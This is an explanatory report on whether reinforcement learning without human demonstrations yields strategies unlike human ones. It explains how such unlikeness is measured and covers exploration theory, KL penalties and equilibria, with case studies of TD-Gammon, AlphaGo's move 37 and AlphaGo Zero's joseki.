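# Does reinforcement learning without human demonstrations find strategies unlike human ones? Evidence from complex games and from code-writing models

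## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer program tries actions and receives a numerical score for the result, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have used RL to build programs that play backgammon, Go, chess and several video games, and some of these programs play better than any person. Researchers now also use RL to teach language models, which are programs that generate text, to write code. In both cases, the builders can train the program to copy people before RL begins, or skip that step.

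Suppose two programs learn the same game. One first learns to predict human moves from a large archive of human games, then improves by reinforcement learning (RL). The other starts with random moves and never sees a human game. Do they end up playing alike, and does either play unlike people?

DeepMind ran something close to this comparison in Go with its program AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two neural networks of the same design, one trained to predict the moves of human experts and the other trained purely on games against itself. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers concluded that their program "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". They were right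 to say "may", because a program that fails to predict a professional's move may have found a plan nobody had thought of, or may just have picked the other of two equally good points. The human-trained network also had no RL afterwards, so it had only half the training of the first program imagined above.

### One small game

A *policy* is the rule a player uses to choose moves. In each position, it gives every possible move a probability. In current programs, the policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a policy with random parameters gives each square on an empty board a probability of about one in nine.

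The *reward* here is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the program receives it only when the game ends. RL raises the probability of moves the program made in games it won and lowers the probability of moves it made in games it lost. One game is poor evidence, since a lost game can easily contain good moves, but over many thousands of games the good moves become more probable.

The program also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the opponent is a copy or past version of the learner, as defined in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The opponent then improves along with the learner, and no human player is needed.

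*Imitation learning*, or supervised learning on human data, trains a policy to predict what people did. Suppose a school club has records of 1,000 games, which serve as *human demonstrations*. The first player took the centre in 600 of them, a corner in 390 and one of the four side squares in 10. A policy trained to predict these moves will open in the centre about 60% of the time, in a corner about 39% and on a side square about 1%. The training doesn't use reward, so the policy copies losing habits as closely as winning ones.

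Starting RL from that policy is called *human initialisation*, and starting it from random parameters, with no demonstrations, is called *learning from scratch*. The program that starts from random parameters opens on a side square in about 44% of its early games (four squares out of nine) and the imitator in 1%, so at first the imitator gets far less experience of that opening. Whether this matters in the end depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, every opening leads to a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Once both programs have stopped making mistakes, the reward no longer favours any opening, and the imitator can keep a habit from the school club until the end of training. In a game where one opening wins more often, both programs learn to prefer it, provided that each tries it often enough.

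*Elo* ratings measure a player's strength but don't describe style. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw worth half a win. Silver and colleagues translate a gap of 200 points into a 75% chance of winning. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players who earned them. For example, a program that has played only its own earlier versions can have a rating of 3000 that doesn't indicate how well it would do in a human club.

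### What "unlike human play" can mean

People who call a program's play inhuman may mean any of four things: that the play is rare in human records, that experts of the time judged it wrong, that it is stronger than human play, or that human hands or memory could not produce it. These claims are often made together, but none implies the others. For example, the school club might have a coach who wrongly teaches that a corner is a bad opening move but does not object to the side squares.

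A program that opens on a side square makes a move that is rare in the records, but the coach doesn't object to it, it earns no better results than any other opening, and a child could copy it. A program that opens in a corner goes against expert opinion, but the players did the same in 390 of the 1,000 games, and the program has no more success with it than they did. A program that plays only common moves the coach approves of, and never slips, is stronger than every member of the club, although no single move would surprise anybody and a patient child could learn to play the same way. A program that plays like an average member, slips included, but on 10,000 boards at once, does something no person could do, although its play on any one board would be unremarkable.

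Strength is a property of the whole policy, whereas a single move can be rare or go against expert judgment. A program can therefore be far stronger than people by doing familiar things more reliably, so a lopsided score against a champion is weak evidence of new ideas. In this report, a *non-human strategy* is a way of playing or of solving a problem that is rare or absent in human records of the time, whether it is brilliant, harmless or bad.

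### Measuring unlikeness

The most common measure is *move-matching accuracy*, which is how often the move a policy rates most probable is the one a person played, across positions from real human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used games from the online chess site Lichess. They sorted the games by the players' ratings into nine bands, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each. They excluded the first ten moves of each game (five by each player) and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, leaving roughly 500,000 positions per band.

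On these positions Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by self-play, matched at most 46% of human moves. Different versions of Stockfish, a conventional chess program that then evaluated positions using rules from human experts, matched between 33% and 41%. Maia, a network of Leela's general type that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained on human games, matched almost 53%. So by this measure Stockfish resembled human players less than Leela did, despite its built-in human knowledge. Playing strength alone did not determine how often a program matched human moves, since the strongest Stockfish versions in the test differed a good deal in strength but matched at nearly the same rate.

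Leela's 46% is best compared with Maia's score on the same positions, which was about 7 points higher among the 1900-rated players. The other 54% is a poor measure of how alien Leela's play is, because no model comes close to predicting human moves perfectly. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, a later network built to predict human moves, reached 57.1% on a different set of Lichess positions. Players of equal rating disagree with each other, and *maia v1*, Maia Chess' web page for the original project, adds that the same person might choose differently on seeing a position twice. Personal habit explains some of the moves that Maia misses. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting Maia to one individual gains 4 to 5 percentage points if at least 5,000 of that person's games are available. Time pressure explains some too. *Temporal Conditioning for Human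 Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that uses time information and beats Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 points when players are desperately short of time. Scrambling the model's time inputs removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points.

A low score can also have more than one cause. The weakest Leela version in the test played almost at random and matched people at most 26% of the time, because of weak play rather than original ideas. The score also depends on the mix of positions, since every program matched people more often where one move was clearly best, such as recapturing a piece. Researchers who discard the opening moves to keep memorised sequences out of the test also discard the part of the game where a departure from human theory would be easiest to see.

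Researchers can also reverse the comparison and measure the probability that a policy trained on human games gives to the machine's move. For the side-square opening, the school club's imitator would give 1%. This measure is finer than a count of matches. If the human-trained policy gives one move 41% and another 40%, a program that prefers the second scores a miss under move-matching, although two in five people would have played that move. *UniMaia* (2026) makes a related distinction when scoring predictors of human chess. It records whether the predictor's top move was the human one and, separately, how much probability the predictor gave to the human move.

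Whether a strategy is unlike human ones depends on which humans it is compared with. For Go, the self-play program KataGo now comes with a second network that imitates people. The release announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* explains that the user can set the rank of the player to imitate, or choose professional play from a given year as far back as 1800. The network's predictions of professional play change very sharply around 2017 and 2018, when self-taught programs had just appeared, for one early move, the invasion of a corner at its 3-3 point (the intersection three lines in from both edges). The same move is therefore rare at one setting and routine at another. In the discussion under the announcement, a post about guessing a player's rank from the network's probabilities also raises doubt about how far to trust the network on moves to which it gives a very low probability. Those moves are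 the ones of most interest here, but a human-trained network was trained on hardly any examples of them, so it has little basis for estimating that a move is one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred thousand.

The remaining method is to search a database and count the moves or openings that no recorded human had played. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, did this for professional Go between 1950 and 2021, to study people rather than programs. In each game they looked for the first move that made the whole sequence so far new to the record, and counted it as more novel the earlier it came. The difficulty is that ordinary games soon reach unrecorded positions. More than half of these novel moves came before move 10, and 99% of openings had become unprecedented by move 21. Chess is similar. According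 to Maia Chess, the vast majority of positions in real games occur only once. Counting smaller patterns, such as the sequence of moves in one corner, avoids some of this problem but requires deciding which patterns matter.

Human records also change. As the database grows, the first novel move comes later in newer games, an effect that Shin and colleagues note in their results. A more serious problem is that the record after 2016 includes games by people who had studied machine play. An invention that professionals copied from a program in 2017 looks human in a database that runs to 2021. A fair test of a program's originality therefore needs a record that ends before the program's games became public.

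All of these measures concern how rare a move is. Showing that experts thought a move was wrong requires their comments from the time, ideally made before they knew the result. Match results establish how strong the play is, and counts of actions per minute or reaction times help determine whether a human could physically carry it out.

### What "without human data" leaves in

The phrase usually means "without human demonstrations". Training can still include other human contributions, which vary greatly in how much strategy they contain.

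The rules of the game are the clearest case. Silver and colleagues give an unusually explicit list of what AlphaGo Zero had. It had the legal moves in every position and could simulate what followed from them. It also had a scoring rule that works even when the players stop before settling their borders. Its network took in the position as a 19 × 19 grid, matching the board, and its training used the fact that a Go position has the same value when rotated or reflected. It did not have a list of sensible moves. Previous programs never filled in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero could.

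*Input features* are facts about a position that the builders compute and give to the policy. A noughts-and-crosses program might receive only the nine squares, or it might also receive a signal that the opponent has two in a row. That signal is a small piece of human strategy, because somebody decided that two in a row is worth noticing. DeepMind (2017) stresses that AlphaGo Zero took only the black and white stones as input, whereas earlier versions had a small number of hand-engineered features. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it was initialised from human games and also had handcrafted features, so a match between the two programs cannot isolate the effect of the human games.

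*Reward shaping* rewards the program for intermediate achievements, say 0.1 for every two in a row. The rewards reflect a view of how people win, which may lead the program to human-looking play or to collecting pairs for their own sake. *Scripted parts* are choices that the builders fix in code instead of leaving to the policy. If the code always opens in the centre, RL cannot teach the program anything about opening on the side. A *curriculum* is the order in which the program meets its tasks or opponents, for instance boards with two empty squares first and the empty board last. Self-play programs before AlphaGo Zero, in games such as chess, checkers and poker, used many aids like these. Silver and colleagues mention hand-chosen piece values, handmade restrictions on the available actions, and existing programs used as training opponents.

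For language models, the largest human input is the training text. A *base model*, the model before RL, is a product of imitation learning because it has learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, including code. RL that starts from a base model therefore counts as human initialisation, even if the model never sees a worked solution during RL. Trainers often also add a *KL penalty*, a training penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, commonly the model from which RL began. A coding model that learns "without human solutions" during RL therefore starts, like the school club's imitator, with the habits of its human sources.

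## What theory predicts about learning with and without human examples

A program that learns a game from scratch starts without human habits, except any that its builders put in. If generations of players avoid a good move because their teachers called it bad, a program that imitates those players starts with the same bias against the move, but a self-taught program does not.

This argument implies that a self-taught program could differ from people, but not that it will. Differences are more likely where several moves are about equally good, as in the opening of noughts and crosses, or where people are wrong about which move is best. RL can only strengthen choices that the program has made, which is a handicap for a program with no human examples to learn from.

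### Finding a plan by chance

Suppose a program gets a reward only if it makes all 20 of the unusual choices in a plan. If it makes each choice with probability 0.1, it completes the plan with probability 0.1^20, or one in 10^20. At a million games per second, it would need about three million years on average to complete the plan once. If human examples raise the probability of each choice to 0.7, the program completes the plan with probability 0.7^20, or about once in 1,250 games, which gives RL successes to reinforce.

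The second figure holds only if people already make these choices. If they avoid them, so that the imitator gives each one a probability of 0.01, the chance falls to 10^−40, far below the beginner's. But if the plan contains a single strange idea within otherwise ordinary play, with nineteen choices at 0.7 and one at 0.001, the chance is about one in 900,000, and a program that plays many millions of games could find it. Human examples can therefore help a program find a non-human plan that branches off from familiar play, but they can also keep it from finding one that is unfamiliar throughout.

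Researchers call the simplest version of this problem a combination lock. In the lock described in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one action at each step leads forward, the other ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the end. A learner that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess the whole sequence correctly in one attempt. *PC-PG* (2020) tested a harder lock with H steps, which random choices open with probability 10^−H. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, succeeded at length 2 and failed on longer locks. That lock also gave a small penalty for each correct step, which trained PPO to leave the correct path early, so the rarity of the final reward was not the only cause of its failures.

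More data does not necessarily fix this. RL programs commonly improve by following a *gradient*, the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise the expected reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a long chain of states with four actions in each, where the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 everywhere. Even when the gradient is computed exactly rather than estimated from samples, it shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. Training then appears to have finished, although the policy is far from optimal.

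A partly competent guide can remove the difficulty. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) let an existing policy play the first part of each attempt and hand over to the learner near the end. As the learner improves, it takes over earlier, until it plays the whole attempt alone. They prove that the number of samples needed then grows polynomially with the length of the task, whereas simple random exploration can need exponentially many. They mainly assume that the guide reaches the kinds of position that an optimal player would reach, even if it chooses badly once there. A program could therefore start from human games and still discover non-human moves, if people reach the right positions but then choose badly. The guarantee no longer applies if the best plan runs through positions that people never reach.

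The combination lock is a worst case, and *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) investigates the conditions under which random choices are enough. Feedback along the way can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. If the 20-step plan gave a separate reward for each correct choice, a learner that remembered each success would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Self-play supplies some of this feedback. One of the two copies wins every game that isn't drawn, so even a beginner receives plenty of rewards, and its opponent is never far above its own level. With a fixed standard, a policy receives no reward until it meets that standard.

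The exponential results also apply only to particular ways of exploring. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* points out that algorithms designed to seek out unfamiliar states need only polynomially many samples on the same chain. Learning from scratch should therefore go well in games with frequent decisive results, but stall on long tasks with rare rewards unless developers add reward shaping, a curriculum, deliberate exploration or human examples.

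### What a KL penalty does to unusual moves

Human initialisation determines where training starts, and its influence can fade. A KL penalty for diverging from a human-trained reference policy continues to influence training for as long as it is applied. DeepMind used one in AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program.

The effect of the penalty can be worked out exactly for a single choice. Let π(a) be the probability that the new policy gives to move a, π₀(a) the probability under the reference policy, and r(a) the reward. Training tries to maximise

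Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the two policies have separated, and β is the price of that separation. The probabilities must add up to 1, which adds a constant λ to the calculation. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

r(a) − β (log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0,

and solving for π(a) gives

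π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the result as the base policy, exponentially tilted by the reward. The formula itself is older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) follows it back to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

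The reference policy might give an unusual move a probability of 0.0001 and a familiar one 0.9999, even though the unusual move earns 0.2 more reward. Z cancels when one move's new probability is divided by the other's, so the new odds of the unusual move are its old odds multiplied by exp(0.2/β).

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Final probability of the unusual move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
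| 0.05 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 485 million | 99.998% |

The moves are equally likely when β is about 0.022, and small changes in β around that value shift their probabilities sharply. We therefore can't tell much about how free a program trained with a KL penalty is to depart from human play unless we also know β and the scale of the rewards. The rarity of the move also matters. If its reference probability were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, its probability after training at β = 0.02 would be about 2%.

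A move with reference probability zero stays at zero for every β, because the formula multiplies the reference probability. Neural policies usually give every available move some positive probability, so an exact zero usually means that the builders removed the move from the list. A tiny probability can have much the same effect in practice. The formula describes the result of perfect training, but a program that gives a move a 1 in 10,000 chance will need about 10,000 attempts to see its reward once.

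*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies this obstacle for language models. It defines *coverage* as the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the best penalised policy and its probability under the reference policy. In the two-move case at β = 0.02, coverage is 0.69 divided by 0.0001, or about 6,900. Any algorithm that can use the model only by sampling from it needs a minimum number of samples, on the order of the coverage or exp(R/β), whichever is smaller, where R is the largest possible reward. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need scoring, but it cannot lower this minimum. Foster and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of policies, roughly equivalent to networks in which training changes only the last layer. Researchers disagree about how closely the limit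 applies to real coding models.

For a series of moves, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the same formula but replaces the immediate reward with the move's long-run value, which includes later rewards and penalties. The penalties add up along a plan. Suppose the 20-choice plan earns 1 and everything else earns 0. At β = 0.1, a single choice with reference probability 0.1 that earned the same reward would end up with a probability above 99.9%, but the plan would stay below one in a trillion if each of its 20 choices had reference probability 0.1. If each had reference probability 0.7, the whole plan would be more likely than not. A penalty for departing from human play should therefore allow isolated surprises more readily than long unfamiliar plans.

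The reference policy doesn't have to be based on human play. If it gives every move the same probability, the penalty for departing from it acts as a reward for randomness and gives the program no added incentive to play like people.

### Equal results and different styles

In a game, the reward for a move also depends on the opponent. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. A game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess or Go.

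In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same expected reward. Let u(A, B) be that reward when the first player uses policy A and the second uses policy B, and suppose that (A, B) and (A′, B′) are both equilibria. The second player cannot gain by switching from B to B′ against A, so u(A, B) is at most u(A, B′). The first player cannot gain by switching from A′ to A against B′, so u(A, B′) is at most u(A′, B′). Therefore u(A, B) is at most u(A′, B′), and the same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives the reverse, so the two rewards are equal. It also follows that (A, B′) is an equilibrium. If two separate training runs each reach an equilibrium, a player from one can therefore face a player from the other, and each still gets at least its equilibrium reward on average.

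Two programs, one trained on human games and one trained without them, could thus become equally strong and still prefer different openings. Their results against people could also differ, because an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent but isn't necessarily the best way to beat a weak one. In noughts and crosses, for example, one opening may give a child more chances to make a losing move than another, although both draw against perfect play.

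The prediction depends on training reaching an equilibrium. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) state in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that principled self-play can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts the proof for games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, but warns that self-play may keep cycling through strategies in games with hidden information, such as poker. The two accounts are compatible because the methods with guarantees for poker usually average a policy over all of training instead of relying on its latest version. Full-size Go and chess are far too large for anyone to check whether a program has reached an equilibrium.

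The number of players matters less than the number of competing interests. Bakhtin and colleagues count Dota 2, a video game between two teams, as equivalent to a two-player game because the program's teammates share all their information. With three or more competing interests, the proof above fails even if the rewards sum to zero, because a player who changes policy may help one opponent at the expense of another.

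Cooperation changes the prediction more. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they collide. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. A driver who learned the first will crash into one who learned the second, although each learned a good policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, call such equilibria incompatible conventions. In their traffic simulation, ten programs learned to cross a grid together, and separate training runs settled on opposite sides of the road. The programs did worse with partners from a run that had settled on the other side than with their training partners. Some conventions are also better than others, and a group may be stuck with a poor one because nobody gains by changing alone.

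Human examples serve a different purpose here because they can steer the program towards the convention that people use. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for games in which a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely their partner follows it. They start training from a random policy, but replace its actions with the existing group's wherever they have observed them. This never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the group's convention, and suitable observations enlarge it. The theorem covers simple two-player learning in which the players take turns adopting their best reply, so it is only a guide to what large neural networks will do.

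Training should therefore easily produce non-human strategies in cooperative games, but these may be useless with human partners, however long training lasts. The main tests of this are the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy. In competitive two-player games, an unfamiliar style does not necessarily make a strategy less useful.

### Strategic cycles and the spinning top

A *strategic cycle* exists when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as with rock, scissors and paper. In a real-time strategy game, a fast attack may beat a player who invests in the economy, heavy defence may beat the fast attack, and the investor may outgrow the defender. A self-play program that trains only against its latest version can go round such a cycle indefinitely, with each version beating the one before it but no overall improvement. Elo ratings cannot represent the cycle, because they rate all three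 strategies equally and predict even matches.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents the amount of cycling (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) among strategies of about that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where a few strategies lose to almost everything, and widest at a fairly low level of skill, where a vast number of strategies form cycles. It narrows again towards the top, where skill rather than style decides most games.

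Part of this is a theorem about finite, deterministic two-player zero-sum games. If both players can use their early moves to send a coded message and still have time to win or lose afterwards, each can send the number of its strategy, read the opponent's number, look up in a table who is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any set of results, including one in which the strategies form an enormous cycle. This method gives a cycle of at least 47 strategies in noughts and crosses and at least 2^1000 in Go, where the players encode their messages in the order in which they fill their own halves of the board. These strategies are absurd, as Czarnecki and colleagues recognise, and no human player is likely to use them. The theorem proves that huge cycles exist but does not establish the rest of the shape.

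The evidence for the shape comes from experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues on eight small board games, such as Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. For each game, they built roughly a thousand players from search programs that looked different distances ahead, including some that tried to lose. To measure the width, they found the equilibrium mixture among all the players, removed the players in that mixture as the top layer, and repeated the procedure on the rest. The layers were largest at middling strength. In Blotto, an abstract game about dividing troops between battlefields, the layers kept growing towards the top, which shows that the method does not produce the same shape for every game.

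A ninth data set, of 900 players from AlphaStar's training, had a similar shape but is weaker evidence. Later players were trained to beat earlier ones, so according to the appendix, the shape may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II itself. The board games are much smaller than the ones in which self-taught programs became famous, so applying the shape to full-size Go is an extrapolation.

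Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning. They began with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same strategies, but groups above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost all experiments.

On this account, a program that learns from scratch starts low on the spinning top and has to climb through its widest part, so it should need many varied opponents or some other aid, such as looking ahead. Imitation lets a program start higher, where fewer opponents are enough. Czarnecki and colleagues add that starting higher also restricts the program to stronger strategies, which makes training easier but leaves less of the game explored. The narrow tip describes only which strategies beat which, so strong players could still choose different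 moves. Real games also do not divide into neat layers in which every strong strategy beats every weaker one, so an outsider with a strange and generally poor strategy might beat a program that never met anything like it in training.

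## Records of machine play in backgammon, Go and chess

Most of the famous machine moves that people had overlooked or dismissed come from four programs: TD-Gammon in backgammon, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero in Go, and AlphaZero in chess. Not all of them learned without human games. AlphaGo, whose move against the professional Lee Sedol is the best known of these, first learned from an archive of human games.

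The programs also differ in how far they *search* during play, trying out continuations of the current position before choosing a move. Searching can lead a program to play a move that its trained network alone would have rejected, so the table lists search separately from the human contributions to training.

| Program | Human games in training | Other human help | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
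| TD-Gammon 1.0 (1991) | None | Handcrafted features | None beyond comparing the legal moves |
| TD-Gammon 2.0 and 2.1 (from 1992) | None | Handcrafted features | Two moves deep |
| AlphaGo, version that played Lee Sedol (2016) | About 160,000 | Handcrafted features and rules for fast trial games | Large tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Rules and symmetries of the board | Large tree search |
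| AlphaZero in chess (2017) | None | Rules of the game | Large tree search |

### TD-Gammon's opening moves

Backgammon players race their checkers around a board by rolling two dice. A lone checker is at risk, because an opponent who lands on it *hits* it and sends it back to the far end. Two checkers on the same point are safe and stop the opponent from landing there.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the game to test a learning method that needs no teacher. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, applied it to backgammon using the results of self-play, and Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the program that followed. Its network estimates the result of the game from each position, and the program makes the legal move with the best estimate. After move t, training changes the network's parameters by

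α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k], summed over k from 1 to t.

Y[t] is the estimate at move t, ∇Y[k] is the gradient of the estimate at move k, α is a small constant and λ is between 0 and 1. If the estimated chance of winning falls from 60% to 52%, the network lowers its estimate for the earlier position. With λ = 0.5, it also corrects its estimate for the position before that at half strength, and for the one before that at a quarter. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate, and no human opinions are used in the calculation.

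In Tesauro's first experiments, the network received only the number of checkers on each point. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks was about as strong as Neurogammon, his earlier program, trained on expert games. For TD-Gammon 1.0 and all later versions, he added the features he had designed for Neurogammon, which encode concepts experts use. The surprising plays that made TD-Gammon famous come from these versions, so the program found them without human games but with some human ideas about what matters in a position.

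TD-Gammon's clearest surprise was how it played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, called *slotting*, leaves a lone checker where the opponent is likely to hit it, but quickly builds a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon instead *split* its two back checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. Both plays move one checker one point, so the difficulty for people was entirely in judging which was better.

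In 1992, Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an article that included the program's *rollouts* of the two plays. In a rollout, the program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. The split did better. A few top players tried it and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, nearly all players chose the split, and the slot had almost disappeared from tournaments.

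The rollout is slightly circular evidence, because TD-Gammon played both sides of the games that supported its own choice. If it played slotted positions badly, it would have underrated the slot. Tesauro acknowledges this, but replies that experts had found rollouts reliable in most normal positions even when the program was only of intermediate strength. The tournament successes don't depend on the program's play in the same way, although top players who adopt a new opening can win for many other reasons.

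In the final match of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled double 4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He hit a checker with two of them and used the other two to bring a pair of checkers from his 11 point to his 7 point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon recommended the same hit, but would have used the other two moves to advance two back checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts would traditionally have rejected this because they considered the 21 point a better defensive base and the 7 point a better place for a block. In TD-Gammon's rollout, its own play scored nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's, and Tesauro reports that experts came to value the 17 point more highly.

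The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. Tesauro argues that these errors largely cancel when the network compares two plays, because it makes similar errors on similar positions.

TD-Gammon changed the best players' minds about parts of backgammon before it was stronger than they were. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against Robertie and two other experts in late 1991. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost to Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's leading analysts, thought its positional judgment was far better than his own, but noticed faults in technical positions where a person could calculate the answer. A program can evidently correct expert opinion about one part of a game while it is still weaker overall. Robertie made the modest claim that the program had found genuinely new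 strategies "in at least a few cases".

Self-taught backgammon programs succeeded partly because of the game itself. Tesauro points out that the dice force a program into positions it would not have chosen, so it explores more than it would in a game without chance. Go and chess have no dice, so AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero added variety during training by mixing random noise into the network's move probabilities and choosing their early moves partly at random. The learning method may also have mattered less than expected. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair obtained a competitive network without reinforcement learning. They started with all parameters at zero and improved the best network so far through simple trial and error.

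### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won four of them. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, which by traditional standards gave Lee too much territory along the side.

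David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, said afterwards that the network trained on human games had estimated the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. Lee took unusually long to answer. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the match, called the move "creative" and "unique", and most professionals would not have considered it. An Younggil, another professional, found it "rare and intriguing", but he praised Lee's reply too and thought control of the game shifted several times before the endgame. AlphaGo's win is therefore weak evidence that this move was good.

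AlphaGo learned from human games before it played move 37, though the move is often cited as an example of what a machine can discover without human teachers. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on about 30 million moves from games by strong players on an internet Go server. It then improved this network by RL and used AlphaGo's games against itself to train a second network, which estimated the winner from a position. Move 37 shows that a program that starts from human play can still choose a move that its human examples made very unlikely. We can't tell from it whether a program without those examples would have been more likely to choose the same move.

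There is also no base rate for such moves. AlphaGo placed 517 stones in the five games, and commentators picked out a handful. Judging how unusual its play was as a whole would require the human-trained network's probability for each of those stones and each of Lee's. A low probability means little on its own, because most empty points on a Go board are obviously bad places to play.

Some of AlphaGo's other odd moves have a simpler explanation. Its reward depended on winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Late in the second game, move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators took it for a blatant mistake. An suggested reading such slack moves as a declaration of victory instead. Human players also want to win, but they commonly judge how safe a lead is by its size. A program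 that ignores the size of its lead will make moves that look strange to them, even if it has found nothing new in the position.

### What AlphaGo Zero found, kept and dropped

AlphaGo Zero provides a better test because it trained without human games. Silver and colleagues followed its development over a three-day training run of 4.9 million games, particularly its use of *joseki*, established corner sequences that professionals regard as fair to both sides.

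After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. At 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of territory, influence, and judging which groups of stones can survive. At 70 hours, it played balanced games with several battles at once. By then it had learned most of what a Go textbook covers, including standard tactics and endgame play.

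Human beginners at Go learn about ladders almost at once, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. In a *ladder*, a player chases a stone diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every step. Whether the chase succeeds depends on the stones in its path, which may be on the far side of the board. A likely reason for the delay is that a person can follow the diagonal with a simple rule, whereas the network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer and has to connect stones that are far apart.

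Silver and colleagues also recorded when five joseki common in human professional play first appeared in the self-play games. The five included the small avalanche and "attach and draw back". Their appearance is evidence that the program reached human ideas independently, but a sequence could turn up once by accident, because AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round of training, with deliberate randomness. The scales on their frequency plots end at 0.4% or lower, so all five also remained rare.

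The sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often at different stages are more informative. At 10 hours of training, it most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played a form of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also commonly used. It then replaced this with a variation that people had not recorded, and by the end of training it preferred joseki variants that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown.

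Whether the 3-3 invasion counts as a human strategy depends on when in the game it occurs. Professionals had long known the corner sequence, but before 2017 they usually waited until later in the game to begin it.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that the program developed "unconventional strategies and creative new moves" that surpassed those in the earlier matches against Lee and the Chinese champion Ke Jie. They don't say how many of its moves fit this description. The larger AlphaGo Zero network's first choice matched the professional's move in 51.3% of positions from professional games, only three percentage points below the rate for the network trained on human games.

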